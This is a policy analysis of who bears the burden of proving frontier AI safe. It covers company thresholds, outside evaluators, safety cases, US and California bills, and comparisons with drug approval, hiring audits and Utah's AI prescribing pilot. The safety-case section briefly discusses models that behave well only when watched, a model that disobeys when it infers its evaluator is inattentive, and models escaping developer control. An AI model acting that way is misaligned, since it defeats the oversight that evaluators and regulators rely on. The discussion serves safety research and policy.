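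Before releasing Astra, OpenAI used the same two conditions for its Critical threshold as it had in August, and then declared that the model met them. Keeping the conditions was easier because meeting them did not stop the release.

### Who checks the companies

Outsiders can read a company's threshold and published scores, but they usually can't tell whether the testers tried hard enough or whether the safeguards work. *ChatGPT Agent*, a forum post on OpenAI's 2025 decision, called any claim to meet the company's High security standard "basically unfalsifiable from the outside".

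METR has had more access than most outside reviewers. In May 2026 it used unpublished company material to review Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little catastrophic risk by automating AI research. METR released its original review and an updated one covering changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report (METR, 2026). METR takes no payment for such work, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though companies have given it access and free use of their models.

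On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR employees access similar to its own staff's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. METR has since published an assessment of how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic that month, which is directly relevant to the threshold Anthropic rewrote in July.

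OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with the company and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication. A short delay may be harmless when it gives the company time to fix a security flaw, but it matters more if a model goes on sale before the public learns that an assessor doubted its classification.

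The written policy gives outsiders a narrower role than these arrangements do. Under version 3.4, Anthropic must obtain an external review only if it concludes that a model has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public risk report leaves out important information, though the trust can also ask for one. Reviewers may criticise the company freely but must keep its confidential information secret. The review isn't compulsory if Anthropic can't tell whether a model has crossed the threshold, which is when an independent opinion would be most useful.

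The comparison with bank examiners is also limited, because examiners generally work for regulators and a bank cannot choose them, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI select their assessors and grant them access. METR works inside both companies, which probably helps it notice when one is less careful than the other, but also means that much of its work depends on the goodwill of the firms it judges. An assessor who thinks a model is above a threshold can publish that opinion, subject to redactions. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still normally make the decision, and an outsider could refuse a release only under something like the licensing laws some legislators have proposed.

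## Bills and proposals that would make developers prove safety first

Anthropic and OpenAI release a model once they are satisfied with their own evidence. Some researchers and legislators want developers to convince a government first. Under their approach, the law would presume that a powerful AI model is too dangerous to release until its developer showed otherwise, much as American law has treated new drugs since 1962. In 2024 researchers described in some detail what such proof might contain. American legislators have since moved toward the opposite rule, and the two best-known federal texts of 2026 would require the government to prove danger.

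### What a safety case contains

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. Six British industries use them. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapted the idea to AI catastrophes, meaning events on the scale of thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. The developer writes the case, and a regulator or industry committee assesses it.

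The developer first describes everything it will deploy, including the software and staff around the model. It then lists the outcomes it must prevent, such as a copy of the model leaving the company's servers. It also justifies its assumptions about the setting, such as the assumption that business customers will obey the terms of service. Finally, it divides the system into parts and argues that they are unlikely to cause any of those outcomes, either alone or together.

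Clymer and colleagues describe four kinds of argument a developer could use:

- **Inability:** The model could not cause a catastrophe even without restrictions. Testers train it to do simpler versions of dangerous tasks, and it still fails.
- **Control:** The model might be capable of it, but monitoring and other safeguards would stop the model and its users.
- **Trustworthiness:** The model could do great harm but reliably behaves as intended.
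- **Deference:** AI advisers that have already proved at least as reliable as human experts judge the system to be safe.

Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move down this list as models improve. Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 fits this pattern. The company could no longer make an inability argument, so it made a control argument based on its classifiers. Trustworthiness is harder to show, because testers may never try the rare input that makes a model misbehave, and a model could behave well only until it has an opportunity to misbehave. Clymer and colleagues thought ruling this out would probably take fundamental research advances.

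A developer that bears the burden of persuasion will present its most favourable evidence. Clymer and colleagues therefore suggest that evaluators also read a "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous. Auditors would keep checking after release and could withdraw approval if an assumption turned out to be false.

### Who sets the acceptable risk

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes that regulators choose which risks matter and set the maximum acceptable probability of each. Developers would then have to show that their activities stay below those limits, and a lack of evidence of danger would not be enough.

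Developers could offer evidence about a model's behaviour, internal workings and training, and about their own security, safety culture and emergency plans. One proposed test uses two models that give identical answers, although one would disobey if it inferred that its evaluator was not paying attention. The developer has to identify the deceptive model from the models' internal workings alone. Passing would be much better evidence than good behaviour, since both models behave well. But Wasil and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that research on models' internal workings had not yet produced findings that would meaningfully strengthen a safety argument.

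Their illustrative limits are 1 in 100,000 for a major global security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons, 1 in 10,000 for a widespread increase in discrimination, and 1 in 1,000 for an economic shock that society has not prepared for. Clymer and colleagues use 0.1% as an example for catastrophes generally. Under the threshold formula in the first section, a limit of 0.1% implies that a missed catastrophe is about 1,000 times as bad as a needless restriction, and a limit of 1 in 100,000 implies that it is about 100,000 times as bad. Choosing a limit is therefore a judgement about other people's lives and livelihoods, which is a good reason not to leave it to the company that wants to sell the model.

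A risk limit must also specify what it covers. Clymer and colleagues apply theirs to one deployment over a set period, after which the regulator reassesses it. If a regulator approved 30 such deployments, each with an independent 0.1% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 3%.

Showing that a model meets a risk limit is much harder than setting one. Wasil and colleagues point to nuclear power, where a reactor's designers must show that they expect core damage less than once in 10,000 years. Engineers can calculate that figure from the known failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies. An AI developer might similarly estimate a 1 in 100 chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards, a 1 in 100 chance that the attacker can then make a weapon, and a 1 in 10 chance that nobody intervenes. The product is 1 in 100,000. But if each estimate is too low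 by a factor of three, the real risk is 27 times higher. The steps are probably not independent either, since somebody skilled enough to beat the safeguards is also more likely to succeed at the rest.

### If nobody can meet the standard

Critics object that a burden of proof this heavy amounts to a ban, and Wasil and colleagues partly accept this. They endorse a principle from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary risk framework that development and deployment should "cease in a safe manner" when risks are unacceptable, until someone can manage them.

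The objection is strongest if the regulator accepts only inability arguments. Opus 4 would have failed that standard in 2025, and so would most of the more capable models since. The objection is weaker if the regulator also accepts control arguments, because a developer can then improve its safeguards and try again. A safety case also applies to a particular setting, so a regulator that refused a worldwide release could still allow a model for vetted laboratories, for three months, or without internet access.

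A regulator could demand proof of safety without specifying what would suffice, which would create a moratorium that no legislature had voted for. Clymer and colleagues recommend publishing guidelines on how evaluators will judge safety cases, and turning these into firm standards where possible. Developers could then at least find out in advance whether they could meet the standard.

### The comparison with drug approval

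Proposals for an "FDA for AI" became common in 2023, when the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus recommended one to Congress. *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Carpenter, 2024) examines what such an agency would need. Carpenter, a political scientist who has studied the FDA's history, defines approval regulation as the power both to make a company run experiments before selling a product and to decide from the results whether the company may sell it. He and Carson Ezell later developed the argument in *An FDA for AI?* (2024), concluding that approval regulation would fit the most advanced AI models badly if governments applied it simplistically.

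One difficulty is that drug regulators usually know which harms to look for, while nobody has a comparable list for AI. Many drugs put heavy demands on the liver, for example, so drug researchers have developed standard measurements of liver damage and statistical models of how often it occurs. Carpenter suggests that imagining possible AI disasters may be at least as important as assigning probabilities to them, which counts against relying too heavily on limits such as 1 in 100,000. Developers also have no clear result to aim for. A cancer trial can measure whether patients live longer, but there is no agreed score at which a model counts as safe.

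The product is also hard to define. A drug's molecule stays the same after approval, but a developer can retrain a model, and customers can connect it to tools that make it more capable. Clymer and colleagues note that testers are unlikely to find the best supporting software for any given task, so developers have to argue in a safety case that outsiders won't do much better. A regulator that approved only the original model would miss much of the risk, though approving every update separately would be slow.

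An AI model can also cause harm before it is sold, while a drug that stays in the laboratory endangers few people. The model can be stolen, escape its developer's control or cause damage when the company uses it internally. To prevent this, a regulator would have to act before internal use or even before training, when there is the least evidence about what the model can do. The FDA sees clinical trial results at about the same time as the company, but an AI regulator may not even know that someone is training a dangerous model.

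The AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the technology industry, judged the FDA's record more favourably in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), mainly because the agency's authority over products before they are sold makes companies produce information that would otherwise not exist. Carpenter's account of incentives supports this. A drug company runs more experiments because the regulator's standard is higher than its own, and it behaves well because its future profits depend on new approvals. AI companies release models often, so they would have a similar reason to stay on good terms with a regulator.

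The FDA could use its power well partly because its 1970 regulations specified what an adequate trial looked like. AI regulators have no equivalent yet. The comparison therefore supports making developers run and disclose standard tests more than it supports giving an agency an immediate veto. Carpenter thinks that governments could try parts of approval regulation without committing to a full FDA-style system, and that AI rules may be easier to reverse than rules in other fields. For example, a government could require every large developer to run the same tests for two years before it decides which results should block a release.

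### Large firms and free speech

A requirement to prove safety could also protect the companies that can most easily afford it. If a safety case cost $20 million, it would take 0.2% of annual revenue at a company earning $10 billion and 20% at one earning $100 million. In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for governments to be able to block dangerous models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of trying to lock in its own dominance.

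The usual reply to the complaint about cost is to exempt small companies. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, Anthropic's proposal covered only companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending, and only models trained with more than 10^25 operations. These thresholds answer most of the complaint, but they exempt a small company that trains a dangerous model cheaply. Carpenter also observes that approval regulation is more feasible with fewer producers, so a regulator might come to prefer a concentrated industry.

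The free-speech objection is that a licence to release a model resembles a licence to publish. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the US Supreme Court held that a censor must bear the burden of proof and get a prompt court decision. If judges treated releasing a model as speech, a law that made the developer prove safety first would be very hard to defend. Supporters can reply that a model that breaks into a computer network is acting, not expressing an opinion, and that governments license many dangerous activities. That reply is good for AI agents but weaker for a developer that publishes its model's parameters for others to study, or for a rule that depends on what information a chatbot will give.

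### California's positive safety determination

California's SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, came closer than the later federal bills to putting the burden on developers. The original bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or models with similar performance. A developer could exempt its model by making a "positive safety determination". To do so, it had to be able to reasonably exclude the possibility that the model had, or would come close to having, a hazardous capability, such as helping to make weapons that could kill large numbers of people. The developer also had to allow a margin for safety and for later modifications, and certify its reasons to a new state office under penalty of perjury.

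The bill set a default-to-higher-risk presumption but let developers classify their own models. A developer that could not determine that its model lacked hazardous capabilities could still train it, but had to be able to shut it down, protect it from theft and follow a written safety plan. In Clymer and colleagues' terms, an inability argument removed these duties, and a control argument was the way to comply with them. The researchers called the bill's wording "nebulous" because it did not say what evidence would exclude a hazardous capability.

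Legislators later renamed the exemption and then dropped it. The final bill added a training cost of more than $100 million to the definition of a covered model, and it required every developer of such a model to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms. The amendments also removed the new state office and the threat of perjury. Developers would no longer have had to make a determination at the start, and the attorney general would have had to prove in court that a developer had broken the law.

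The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and that smaller specialised models could be just as dangerous. The earlier comparison of computing thresholds supports his second point, but that point is a better argument for a wider trigger than for having no duty at all.

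After the veto, Newsom convened a working group, and its report led to SB 53. A California State Assembly analysis describes that law as "much narrower than its predecessor" and focused on transparency. Anthropic endorsed the law and contrasted its disclosure requirements with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. A developer covered by SB 53 must publish how it manages catastrophic risk but does not have to convince anyone that the risk is low.

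### Washington in 2026

The federal debate changed in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented cyber capabilities. The White House had spent months dismissing concerns about national security risks from AI, according to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026). In May, Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an executive order under which potentially dangerous models would be released only once proven safe, "just like an FDA drug". The administration did not adopt this as settled policy, and in mid-September Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that President Trump still opposed regulation.

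The main bill before Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July with four colleagues. The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* describes what it would require of developers. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish transparency reports and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Larger developers would also need a safety framework and a yearly independent audit. The largest developers, roughly five companies, would have to hire a licensed organisation to assess them continuously.

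None of this requires a developer to prove that its model is safe. The Secretary of Commerce can suspend a model's development, release or internal use, but only after a written finding of "imminent catastrophic risk". Catastrophic here means at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A provisional order lasts 45 days and a final one 90. The developer gets an expedited hearing, where the government carries the burden of proof.

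The government would have to carry the burden of proof with very little evidence of its own. According to the same commentary, the bill provides no subpoena power, no right to demand documents and no money. The FDA was in a similar position with ephedra. The independent assessors would help, since they must refer an imminent risk to Commerce within 72 hours, but that duty covers only the largest companies.

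Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October, sets a higher bar for blocking a model. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Commerce would first have to petition a federal court and make its case there. The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, meet a similar threshold of harm, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other official could suspend a model.

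The two texts differ mainly in whether the model stays available during a dispute. Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order can keep the model unavailable while the government makes its case, whereas under Anthropic's draft the model apparently stays available until the government persuades a judge. The 1962 and 1938 drug laws differed in the same way.

A reasonable argument for going to court first is that a cabinet secretary who can switch off a company's main product could use that power against a company the administration dislikes, and a judge is a check on this. But the word "imminent" is a problem in both texts. In the first section's example with catastrophic stakes, restriction was worthwhile once the probability of danger exceeded 0.1%. A model with a 5% chance of enabling a mass-casualty attack within the next three years is far above that threshold, yet the government would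 struggle to call the attack imminent.

Anthropic's earlier proposal, from June, was broader: it wanted governments to be able to block or deter models that posed a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", even if the harm was not imminent. A company spokesperson nevertheless told Politico that the draft "represents the proposals" in that framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

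Safety advocates also criticised the draft's rules for evaluators, who would register with Commerce but need no licence. The companies they evaluate could pay them, as long as payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI said that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

 

Anthropic has told lawmakers that it will rewrite the draft's wording about which state laws the bill would override, wording it called "not precise enough." Stanciuc reports no promise to change who must prove what.

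Senators have discussed a plan that comes closer to placing a burden on developers. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) described it as letting the commerce secretary request proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Developers would bear this burden of production only when the secretary asks. According to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), the draft would also override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models.

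The proposals differ most in what happens when the evidence is inconclusive.

| Proposal | Who must prove what | If the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative safety | Developer: risks are below the regulator's limits | No release |
| SB 1047, first text | Developer: no hazardous capability | Release possible, with safeguards |
| SB 1047, final text | State: developer broke its duties, including reasonable care | Developer avoids penalties |
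| FRONTIER Act | Commerce: imminent catastrophic risk | Any suspension ends |
| Anthropic's draft | Commerce, in court: foreseeable and imminent risk | Model stays available |
| Senate plan | Developer, on request: reasonable steps | Not settled |

None of the federal proposals had become law by early December. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action on that bill after its referral to two House committees on the day it was introduced. Senate talks had stalled by late September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026), and Senator Ted Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to* relays a report that disagreements with Anthropic had held up a deal, partly because the company objected to giving Commerce a continuing power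 to block models. Bills that have not passed lapse when this Congress ends in early January, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

### Colorado's presumption of reasonable care

A presumption can also favour the developer. Colorado's 2024 AI Act required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, for example in hiring or lending. If the attorney general sued, the court would presume that a developer had used reasonable care if the developer had carried out the Act's specific duties. These included giving customers documentation about the system's risks, publishing a summary of how it managed them, and reporting any discrimination it discovered.

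A developer that complied with a list of duties was therefore presumed to have been careful. The attorney general could rebut that presumption, perhaps by showing that the developer had ignored clear signs of bias in its own tests. The Act also gave companies a separate defence if they found and corrected a violation themselves while following a recognised risk framework, but they had to prove they had done so.

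Such a presumption gives companies a reason to do the listed work, and small developers can see from the list what they are expected to do. Its value depends on whether completing the list requires care or only paperwork. A vendor could document a CV-screening tool thoroughly and still sell one that ranks qualified women below less qualified men. The attorney general would then have to show that the vendor had been careless despite its complete documentation. The EU's presumption for systems that follow harmonised standards carries the same risk.

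Colorado's presumption never took effect. The Act was due to start in February 2026, but in August 2025 the legislature postponed it to the end of June 2026. In May 2026 the state replaced it with a narrower law that starts in January 2027. The new law relies on notices, explanations and human review of automated decisions, and it drops the general duty of reasonable care to which the presumption applied.

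## Why some presumptions produce evidence and others produce relabelling

Companies facing a presumption under the rules in the table have responded either with a clinical trial or with a new product description, and sometimes both responses have occurred under the same law.

| Case | Trigger | Decider | Evidence needed to rebut | What the public can see | Penalty | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
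| New drugs, US | No general recognition as safe and effective | FDA | Controlled trials | Approvals and the main trials behind them | No sale | Trials, but fewer new drugs |
| Pediatric testing, US | New ingredient, use or dose; for cancer drugs, a molecular target | FDA | Grounds for a waiver, such as impracticable trials | Waiver counts, progress reports, letters about late studies | Letters; fines possible since February 2026 | Studies, often years late |
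| New kinds of device, US | No equivalent on the market | FDA | Proof that lighter controls are enough, or similarity to an older device | Clearances and the older devices cited | No lawful sale | Comparison with an older device |
| Platform workers | Any paid work (California); control of deliveries by algorithm (Spain) | Company, then inspectors and courts | Proof of real independence | Rulings and exemptions | Back payments, fines, prosecution | Exemptions, lawsuits, changed working terms |
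| Listed uses, EU AI Act | Intended purpose on the list | Provider, then national authorities | Proof of a minor role in decisions | Register of exempted systems, partly closed | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | None yet |
| Computing threshold, EU AI Act | 10^25 training operations | European Commission | Proof that the model is well behind the frontier | List of models, without failed or successful rebuttals | Same maximum | Unknown |
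| US federal agencies | One of 15 listed uses | The agency itself | Written notice that AI is not a principal basis | Inventories, often without reasons | No fine, but a non-compliant use must stop | Safeguards, withdrawals and some relabelling |
| AI companies' own rules | Capability the company cannot rule out | The company | Tests showing that the capability is absent | Test scores and policy changes | None from outside | Stricter safeguards, then rewritten thresholds |
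| Bills and proposals | Usually a large training run | Developer, agency or court | A safety case, in the strictest versions | Varies | Blocked release or court penalties | Lobbying over who must prove what |

Only six of the nine cases show how people respond to a presumption in force. The EU's duties for listed uses have not started, outsiders cannot see who has tried to rebut the presumption based on the computing threshold, and none of the federal bills has passed.

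### What each response costs

Suppose that complying with the stricter category costs *C*. A company that tries to rebut the presumption pays *R* for the evidence, and pays *C* as well if it fails. A company that relabels its product pays *L* for the new description. With probability *d* an authority catches it, and it then pays a fine *F* and has to comply after all. If *s* is the chance that a rebuttal succeeds, the expected costs are:

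| Response | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Comply | *C* |
| Rebut | *R* + (1 − *s*) × *C* |
| Relabel | *L* + *d* × (*F* + *C*) |

These numbers are illustrative and do not come from any of the cases. With *C* = 100, *L* = 5, *F* = 200 and *d* = 5%, relabelling costs 5 + 0.05 × 300 = 20, a fifth of the cost of complying. Relabelling costs less than complying until the detection rate reaches about 32%.

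Few regulators inspect close to a third of the products they oversee. If the detection rate stayed at 5%, the fine would have to rise from 200 to 1,800 to make relabelling unprofitable. If companies that got caught only had to comply and paid no fine, relabelling would be profitable until the detection rate reached 95%.

Now suppose that the evidence for a rebuttal costs 30, and that a rebuttal succeeds 90% of the time for a safe system and 10% of the time for a dangerous one. Rebutting then has an expected cost of 40 for the maker of the safe system and 120 for the maker of the dangerous one. Their cheapest responses depend on the detection rate:

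| Detection rate | Safe system | Dangerous system |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 12% | Relabel | Relabel |
| About 12% to 32% | Rebut | Relabel |
| Above about 32% | Rebut | Comply |

A regulator in the middle range could easily misjudge its success. It would receive plenty of honest, favourable evidence from companies with safe systems, while companies with dangerous systems would have relabelled them to keep them out of the category.

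The model explains several of the differences between the cases. If a cancer drug has a molecular target relevant to childhood cancer, the company can avoid testing it in children only by making a different drug, so *L* is far larger than *C* and the detection rate hardly matters. For a supplement seller, *L* may be the cost of printing "maintains healthy cholesterol" instead of "treats high cholesterol". Anthropic had already built most of its stricter safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4, so its remaining *C* was small and it had little reason to try to avoid the requirement.

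Some escapes are legal, which makes *d* irrelevant. A device maker that claims equivalence to an older device does so openly, and the FDA usually agrees. A California occupation that gets an exemption from the legislature also does so openly. A larger inspection budget would not reduce either kind of escape.

The model treats *C* as a single payment, which understates the appeal of delay when the duty is ongoing. For more than three years, Glovo avoided the cost of employing most of its riders, and each month of resistance saved it money even if it eventually lost.

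The model predicts the behaviour of US federal agencies poorly. It implies that nearly every agency would relabel its systems, because agencies face no fine and an official needs only an afternoon to write the notice that removes the safeguards. Yet agencies kept most of the designations that Brookings could trace from 2024 to 2025, and Veterans Affairs reported safeguards for its deployed systems. The officials who choose the label do not personally bear the burden of compliance, and some presumably want the safeguards. The model probably predicts the behaviour of companies better than that of public bodies.

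### Triggers and deciders

Under the cost model, presumptions should work better with five features: a trigger that the regulated party cannot redefine, an independent decision-maker, published reasons for each downgrade, a fix when someone finds a loophole, and a rebuttal that honest applicants can afford. Six cases with observable results are too few to separate the effects of these features. Comparing the same case before and after a change is more informative, because the regulator and the industry stay roughly the same.

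The change in the rules for pediatric cancer drugs is the best evidence for a firm trigger. After Congress changed the trigger from the disease named in the application to the drug's molecular target, companies planned studies they could probably have avoided before and started trials earlier.

California's rule for workers doesn't fit this pattern well. Its trigger is paid work, which a company can hardly redefine, so app-based companies spent about $200 million to change the law instead. A firm trigger prevents relabelling, which is the cheapest way to avoid a rule, but a company with enough at stake may then spend more to avoid it another way. The EU's computing threshold has a different weakness. A provider cannot relabel a model to get it below 10^25 operations, but better training methods can produce a dangerous model below that threshold even when the provider isn't trying to evade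 the rule.

Independent decision-makers have a mixed record. The FDA cleared DePuy's metal-on-metal hip without a clinical study because the legal test was whether the implant resembled earlier devices. An outside decision-maker who applies a poor test can approve a dangerous product as easily as the company could. But when the FDA demanded controlled studies of drugs already on the market, it found that about a third of them were ineffective, something their makers had little reason to discover.

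The AI companies' own rules depart from this pattern in the other direction. Anthropic and OpenAI judged their own products and still chose the stricter category when the evidence was ambiguous. Much of the explanation is that the required safeguards imposed little burden, since both products still went on sale. Anthropic later rewrote the thresholds whose safeguards were harder to achieve. Self-classification seems to work tolerably when the strict category imposes little burden, so an independent decider is most valuable when that category is burdensome.

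### Publicity, repairs and affordable evidence

Published reasons make escapes easier to find, but they do little if nobody acts on the findings. Reporters noticed that Immigration and Customs Enforcement had moved its licence-plate tool to pilot status, but there is no sign that anyone made the agency restore the deleted safeguard entries. In the model, publicity raises *d*, but a higher *d* deters little when detection leads to neither a fine nor an order to comply. The EU's register of exempted systems could have more effect, because authorities can use it to choose which companies to investigate and have the power to fine those companies.

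Closing loopholes does help, but it is slow and tends not to affect those who used them early. The FDA took 15 years to close the orphan-status loophole in pediatric testing, and companies that had already used it kept their designations. A regulator that finds a loophole may also decide to allow it, as the FDA did with wristbands that estimate blood pressure.

The cost of rebutting the presumption helps explain why most device makers rely on similarity to an older device. A De Novo request requires evidence about the device itself and costs far more, and competitors can reuse the result.

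Drug approval fits this pattern poorly, since trials are very expensive and yet drug law has produced more evidence than any other rule in the comparison. Companies with promising drugs run the trials because approval is worth even more than the trials cost. Whether a company can afford the evidence therefore depends on the reward for success as well as the price of the evidence. Some drugs probably never arrived because companies found that price too high.

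A rebuttal can also be too easy. A federal official can write the same short notice for a harmless system and a dangerous one, so it gives an outsider almost no information. The evidence should be easy to produce for a safe system and hard for a dangerous one, which in the model means a large difference in *s*. For biological weapons, nobody has yet found an affordable test with that property. Under the EU's rules for listed uses, a company that profiles job applicants could not use such a test even if it had one, because safety evidence does not count.

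### Hiring tools in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 gives some idea of what can happen without a presumption. Since July 2023, an employer that uses an automated tool to choose whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year. The audit compares the tool's results by sex and by race or ethnicity. The employer must also post a summary of the audit results and notify candidates.

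The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that a tool meets this test when the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way. Two employers using the same software can therefore have different duties. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and an employer that decides it doesn't apply has nothing to file.

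For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acted as job seekers and searched for the audits in October and November 2023, spending up to half an hour on each of 391 employers. Of these, 18 had posted audits and 13 had posted notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law. Some may not use such tools, and others may have decided that theirs fall outside the definition. An employer could also have sent its notices by email, or hidden its audit so well that the students missed it. If half of the 267 employers used a tool that the law covers, 14 audits mean that about a tenth of those employers complied. If only a tenth used one, about half of them complied. Nobody knows how many used one. When the researchers contacted employers, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply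 to them.

The audits that employers did post were suspiciously good. American employment lawyers use a rule of thumb that each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Only nine of the 386 such ratios in the posted audits were below 80%. Yet in interviews for a companion study, people in the audit industry said many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that threshold. Several said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

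This is roughly what the cost model predicts for the middle range of detection rates, where only favourable evidence becomes public. Employers with fairer tools may simply be more willing to have them audited, so this isn't proof. Still, the incentive to hide a bad result is strong. The law does not forbid a biased tool, but other laws may, and a posted audit could help a rejected applicant sue. *Null Compliance* puts the maximum penalty for not posting an audit at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case can cost much more.

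The chance of paying even that penalty was small. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. State auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the department responsible, according to DLA Piper. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies.

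If all 17 were real violations, the department had caught about 6% of them, even among companies it had examined. At that detection rate, and with the model's other numbers, relabelling costs about 23, compared with 100 for complying. According to the Comptroller's announcement, reposted by the local blog 100percentbronx (2025), the department had particular trouble catching violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI.

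The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews with employers and demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. It has since gained money, staff and a new research and analytics division, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), so detection may improve.

Local Law 144 is an imperfect comparison with the nine cases. It requires employers to disclose bias but does not put tools into risk categories or make anyone show that the tools are safe. The duty falls on employers, who mostly rent the software and may have little access to its data. The students searched only about four months after enforcement began, and their sample was mostly employers that hire Cornell graduates. Above all, the city's enforcement was so weak that a presumption might have failed too.

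A fairer test would add a second city with the same inspectors and a presumption that any tool that scores or ranks applicants is covered. An employer that disagreed would have to file its reasons. Employers could still lie about having such a tool, but if any of the 23 that said the law did not apply to them used one, they would have had to explain why it was exempt, and researchers could have counted the exemptions. Outsiders can already make a similar count from the federal inventories, which show that agencies exempted 110 uses in 2025.

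### Loosening the default in stages

A presumption can weaken gradually, before anyone has completely rebutted it. In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments and doctors supervise it less closely as evidence accumulates. The company, Nolla Health, offers only topical treatments, to adults without severe acne. Its system uses a face scan and a questionnaire to choose from preapproved treatments.

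ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages:

1. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before the patient receives it.
2. The system then issues prescriptions itself in a stage covering 500 patients, and a doctor reviews its decisions afterwards, every day.
3. After that, a doctor checks a sample every week.

ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) quotes the company's own description, which differs in places. In that description, two doctors independently approve each prescription for the first 100 patients. Reviews at least once a week cover every second-stage case. In the last stage, reviews cover a monthly sample of 10% of cases, plus every case involving a side effect. To move to the next stage, Nolla must meet safety targets, including 95% agreement with the doctors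 and no serious adverse events, and get written approval from the state. The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight.

This arrangement gives Nolla a better incentive to produce evidence than accelerated approval or a deferred pediatric study gives a drug company, which gets the full market first and owes the evidence later. Nolla has to pay doctors to check every case until it produces the evidence, so delay costs it money. The evidence is also cheap to collect, because Nolla gathers it while treating patients.

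The targets are weaker than they sound. If the system causes a serious adverse event in one patient out of 200, the chance of seeing none among the first 100 patients is still about 61%, though it falls to about 8% among the first 500. Many poor systems would miss the agreement target, but one that agreed with doctors only 92% of the time in the long run would have about an 18% chance of reaching 95% in the first 100 cases. Agreement also does not show that patients got better, and a doctor who sees the system's recommendation first may tend to accept it.

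The reviewers are not fully independent either, since Nolla's chief medical adviser is one of the doctors overseeing the pilot. But the state controls each move to a lighter stage. Its AI office cannot grant relief unless the agency that regulates the profession also signs, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The state's contract with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), lasts 12 months and forbids the company to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the system's outputs, so an injured patient can still sue.

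Utah had already used stages in a pilot with another company, Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions. A doctor reviews the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and about 10% of later ones are sampled at random, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. Counting separately for each class makes sense because good results with one kind of drug may be weak evidence about another. Even so, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern in April 2026. In its reply, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the state thanked the members and said it would try to address their concerns.

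Staged loosening suits acne treatment because decisions are frequent, mistakes usually show up fairly soon, and most do little lasting harm. It would be much less useful for a model that might help somebody make a biological weapon. Even a million harmless conversations would provide little evidence of what the model could do for the rare user who wanted to cause a catastrophe.

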